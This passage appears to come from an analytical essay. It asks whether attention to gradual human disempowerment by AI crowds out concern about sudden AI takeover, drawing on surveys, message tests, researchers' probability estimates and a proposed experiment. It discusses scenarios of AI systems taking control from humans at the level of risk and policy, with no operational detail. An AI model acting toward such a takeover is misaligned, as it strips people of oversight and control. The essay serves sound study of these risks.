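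They also measured private opinions, which don't force people to choose between risks. Someone can rate two risks at eight out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both, and a parliament has time for only a few bills each year. A company can admit to every risk and still choose which one it acts on. The experiment shows that people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, which rules out one way displacement might happen. It doesn't show what happens to money or legislative time. The grant figures are better evidence on money, and they showed no large loss to alignment.

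### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the case against extinction talk more precisely than its supporters usually do. They reconstructed it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
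2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from that harm.

For each supposed effect of talk about existential risk, Risto Uuk and his co-authors asked whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. The researchers found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future, and noted that politicians continue to pass laws about present harms. They concluded that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though some distraction is possible.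 Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

Two parts of the distraction argument are weaker when gradual disempowerment is the alleged distraction and takeover is the neglected danger. The part about hype hardly applies, because investors were already putting large sums into AI before the term "gradual disempowerment" existed. The part about executives is also weak, because economists, trade unions and parliaments would have more to contribute to a debate about gradual disempowerment than to a technical debate about model behaviour.

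The claim about companies framing the discussion applies best to gradual disempowerment. OpenAI's policy paper is mostly about taxes, wages and public wealth, though it lists misaligned systems among the risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that such a strategy would be risky for a company, because frightened officials tend to regulate more. That reply is somewhat weaker here, because officials alarmed by gradual disempowerment would probably regulate how employers and agencies use AI before they regulated AI training.

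Swoboda and colleagues cite Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and the bills he signed on problems such as deepfakes, as evidence that present harms still get politicians' attention. Someone worried about takeover could cite the same record to argue that present harms draw attention away from the risk of takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise mainly because attention is not fixed. Concern about a very large risk can lead people to notice the smaller problems that contribute to it. They admit there can be trade-offs when two risks call for different remedies. For example, someone worried about bias may want to clean up training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves little. Alignment and gradual disempowerment could involve a similar trade-off if funders who expect people to lose control even of obedient AI come to value research on obedience less.

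Swoboda and colleagues also examine the "argument from human frailty", which is closer to what Ngo fears. Its supporters say that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor regulation. Because society already has good reasons to correct these failings, they see little need to spend much on work on takeover. Some of them expect a slow disaster in which existing problems gradually get worse. The argument implies that funders should leave takeover alone, whereas Kulveit and colleagues say only that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. Swoboda and colleagues reply that reducing human failings doesn't rule out work on takeover and may require it, because nobody can tell which failings matter most without studying how a takeover might happen. They add that if every technological disaster counts as human frailty, the argument becomes true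 but useless.

### What makes people want rules

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages make people want to do something about AI, using several themes and 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers that nobody has experienced. They add that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots.

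If familiar AI risks move people and extreme ones don't, politicians have a reason to talk about the familiar ones. But Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use these everyday concerns to build public demand for structural rules that would constrain developers and also reduce the larger risks. The researchers' employers include a foundation and a policy centre that want stronger action on AI. The researchers tested messages about jobs and children, not about a slow loss of control.

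Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) dealt more directly with support for binding rules. Engagious, a research company, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants gave their reactions to scripts about AI risk, which Engagious was trying to make as persuasive as possible. The scripts started with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with six proposals:

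- the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks;
- companies would have to report worrying incidents;
- they would also need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips;
- states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing;
- citizens would have more say over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people can accept rules without fearing a takeover. However, none of the six measures is a pause, and only the kill switch directly provides for stopping a system. Conservatives were more willing to accept particular measures than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would carry on regardless, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

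Engagious also changed how it presented the catastrophic risks. In July it relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August it told participants about the break-in at Hugging Face, which most of them had never heard of, and catastrophe then seemed much more plausible to them. Rewording a milder message also helped. Participants did not believe that AI was making them dumber, but they responded much better to the vaguer claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which is closer to the slow scenario. Engagious gave no figures for these reactions. Every script covered both present and future problems, so the sessions don't show whether hearing about only one kind would have changed support for the rules.

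*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe, assuming unimpeded AI development, rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The question also combined extinction with "severe disempowerment", so we can't tell which of the two the audience had come to fear. But if newcomers are this easily swayed, the first scenario an official hears about could have a large effect on their views.

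None of these tests compared a slow loss of control with a takeover and then measured support for a pause.

### A mild remedy and a strict one

Experiments by climate researchers come closer to testing the charge. A carbon tax, which makes people pay for the emissions they cause, is effective but unpopular. A nudge is a cheap change to how choices are presented, such as signing households up for green electricity unless they opt out. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that offering the nudge reduced support for the tax across six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy. They proposed that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without paying much. The effect disappeared when they played down the cost of the tax and disclosed how little the nudge would achieve.

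That design suits the charge because the milder option competes with the stricter one, as the critics say it does with AI. In the earlier example, Tarn's economics institute is like the nudge, and a rule that stops the training run is like the tax. Someone who hears about the institute might decide that the problem is already being handled.

An equivalent experiment on AI would need four groups. Two would read about an AI takeover and two about gradual disempowerment, in texts of similar length and tone. One group in each pair would also read that AI companies had agreed to fund research on the danger and publish yearly reports about it. Everyone would then say how strongly they supported a law banning the training of more capable models until scientists agreed it was safe and the public consented.

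Researchers could test this charge with existing survey questions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) separately measures support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI, each with three statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Two of the statements on a ban cover AI smarter than humans and the data centres large enough to train it. The third is about sentient machines, so the test should omit it.

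Suppose people who read about takeover rate the law at 5.0 on average, and at 4.8 if they also read about the companies' promises. People who read about gradual disempowerment rate it at 4.6 without the promises and 3.9 with them. The gap between 5.0 and 4.6 shows only that takeover is more frightening. The promises reduce support by 0.7 points in the gradual disempowerment scenario and by only 0.2 in the takeover scenario, and this difference of 0.5 is the evidence that gradual disempowerment provides cover. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the researchers would need about 280 people per group, or 1,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the true difference were half as big, they would need about 4,500 in all, slightly fewer than in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment.

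Researchers could test displacement by asking each participant to divide $100 between alignment research and research on the loss of human influence, and then donating some of the money. A public sample would still be weak evidence about the people critics have in mind, so the experiment would be worth repeating with parliamentary staff and grant-makers, even if only a few hundred took part.

### What researchers say they believe

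Experiments can't easily show why a particular person adopted an idea, but people's stated probabilities offer a clue. Someone who adopted the idea of gradual disempowerment because they find AI takeover uncomfortable to think about would probably give takeover a low probability, or avoid giving one, while someone who takes both scenarios seriously might give high numbers for both.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has argued for years that the slow scenario is neglected, rates both the fast and slow risks as high in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*. He puts the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and goes extinct at about 35%. He sees an additional 50% chance that people survive that stage but gradually hand the economy to machines and then die out from pollution, war or a lack of resources. By his figures, if humanity survives the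 first danger, it has a 77% chance of dying out from the second. He expects a small minority of people to accept their replacement by machines, and guesses that up to 10% of AI developers already do.

These would be odd views for someone looking for a comfortable position in the AI industry. Critch also wants governments to prohibit fully automated AI research that could run out of control, which is a hard constraint. Convenience could more easily explain his choice of work. He thinks industries that serve human needs, such as health care, will help people keep economic power, and he has started a company that uses AI to help patients research their medical questions. One commenter on his essay did not believe this would reduce the risk. Critch may hold his beliefs sincerely and still prefer a remedy he enjoys working on.

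Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That figure covers doom from any cause, so it doesn't show how much of the danger he attributes to gradual disempowerment.

Tom Davidson's critique rates gradual disempowerment about ten times less likely than the main alternatives, but he was estimating something narrower than Critch was. In the scenario Davidson considers unlikely, technical alignment succeeds and everyone still loses control, including heads of state and the owners of AI companies. He expects those few people to keep their power, and counts this as power concentration even if everybody else has lost theirs. The forum commenter who put the slow scenario at about 40% included extreme power concentration in that figure, so Davidson and the commenter may disagree less than their numbers suggest.

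Researchers took slow scenarios seriously long before the 2025 paper. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers how likely each of five scenarios was to be responsible if AI caused an existential catastrophe, and 75 answered. The scenarios included both parts of Christiano's essay and a sudden takeover by one superintelligent system. The average probability for each of the five was between 15% and 18%, so respondents as a group rated Christiano's slow "whimper" about as likely as the takeovers. Individuals disagreed widely, though. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The term "gradual disempowerment" was not yet popular, so it can't have attracted these researchers to the slow scenario.

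One survey result helps the critics. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of how likely a sudden takeover by a single system is. This could reflect a drift towards less alarming ideas, but the survey's organisers suggest that respondents may have come to expect another scenario to happen first. The alternatives included Christiano's "bang", in which many AI systems take over together, and which is no more comforting. In the later interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, takeover was still the most common account of how AI might cause an existential disaster, though some interviewees put more emphasis on structural dangers such as inequality, collapsing institutions and gradual disempowerment.

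Sincere belief explains the interest in gradual disempowerment among researchers who have published probabilities at least as well as convenience does. It explains Critch's interest better, since adding a 50% risk to a 35% one gave him no comfort. But a stated probability is weak evidence of sincerity, because people who have spent years on a danger have a reason to rate it highly. Ngo's prediction also concerns executives and officials, who rarely publish a probability for either scenario. An interviewer could ask them for both probabilities, and for the limits on their own organisation they would accept if their estimates turned out to be right.
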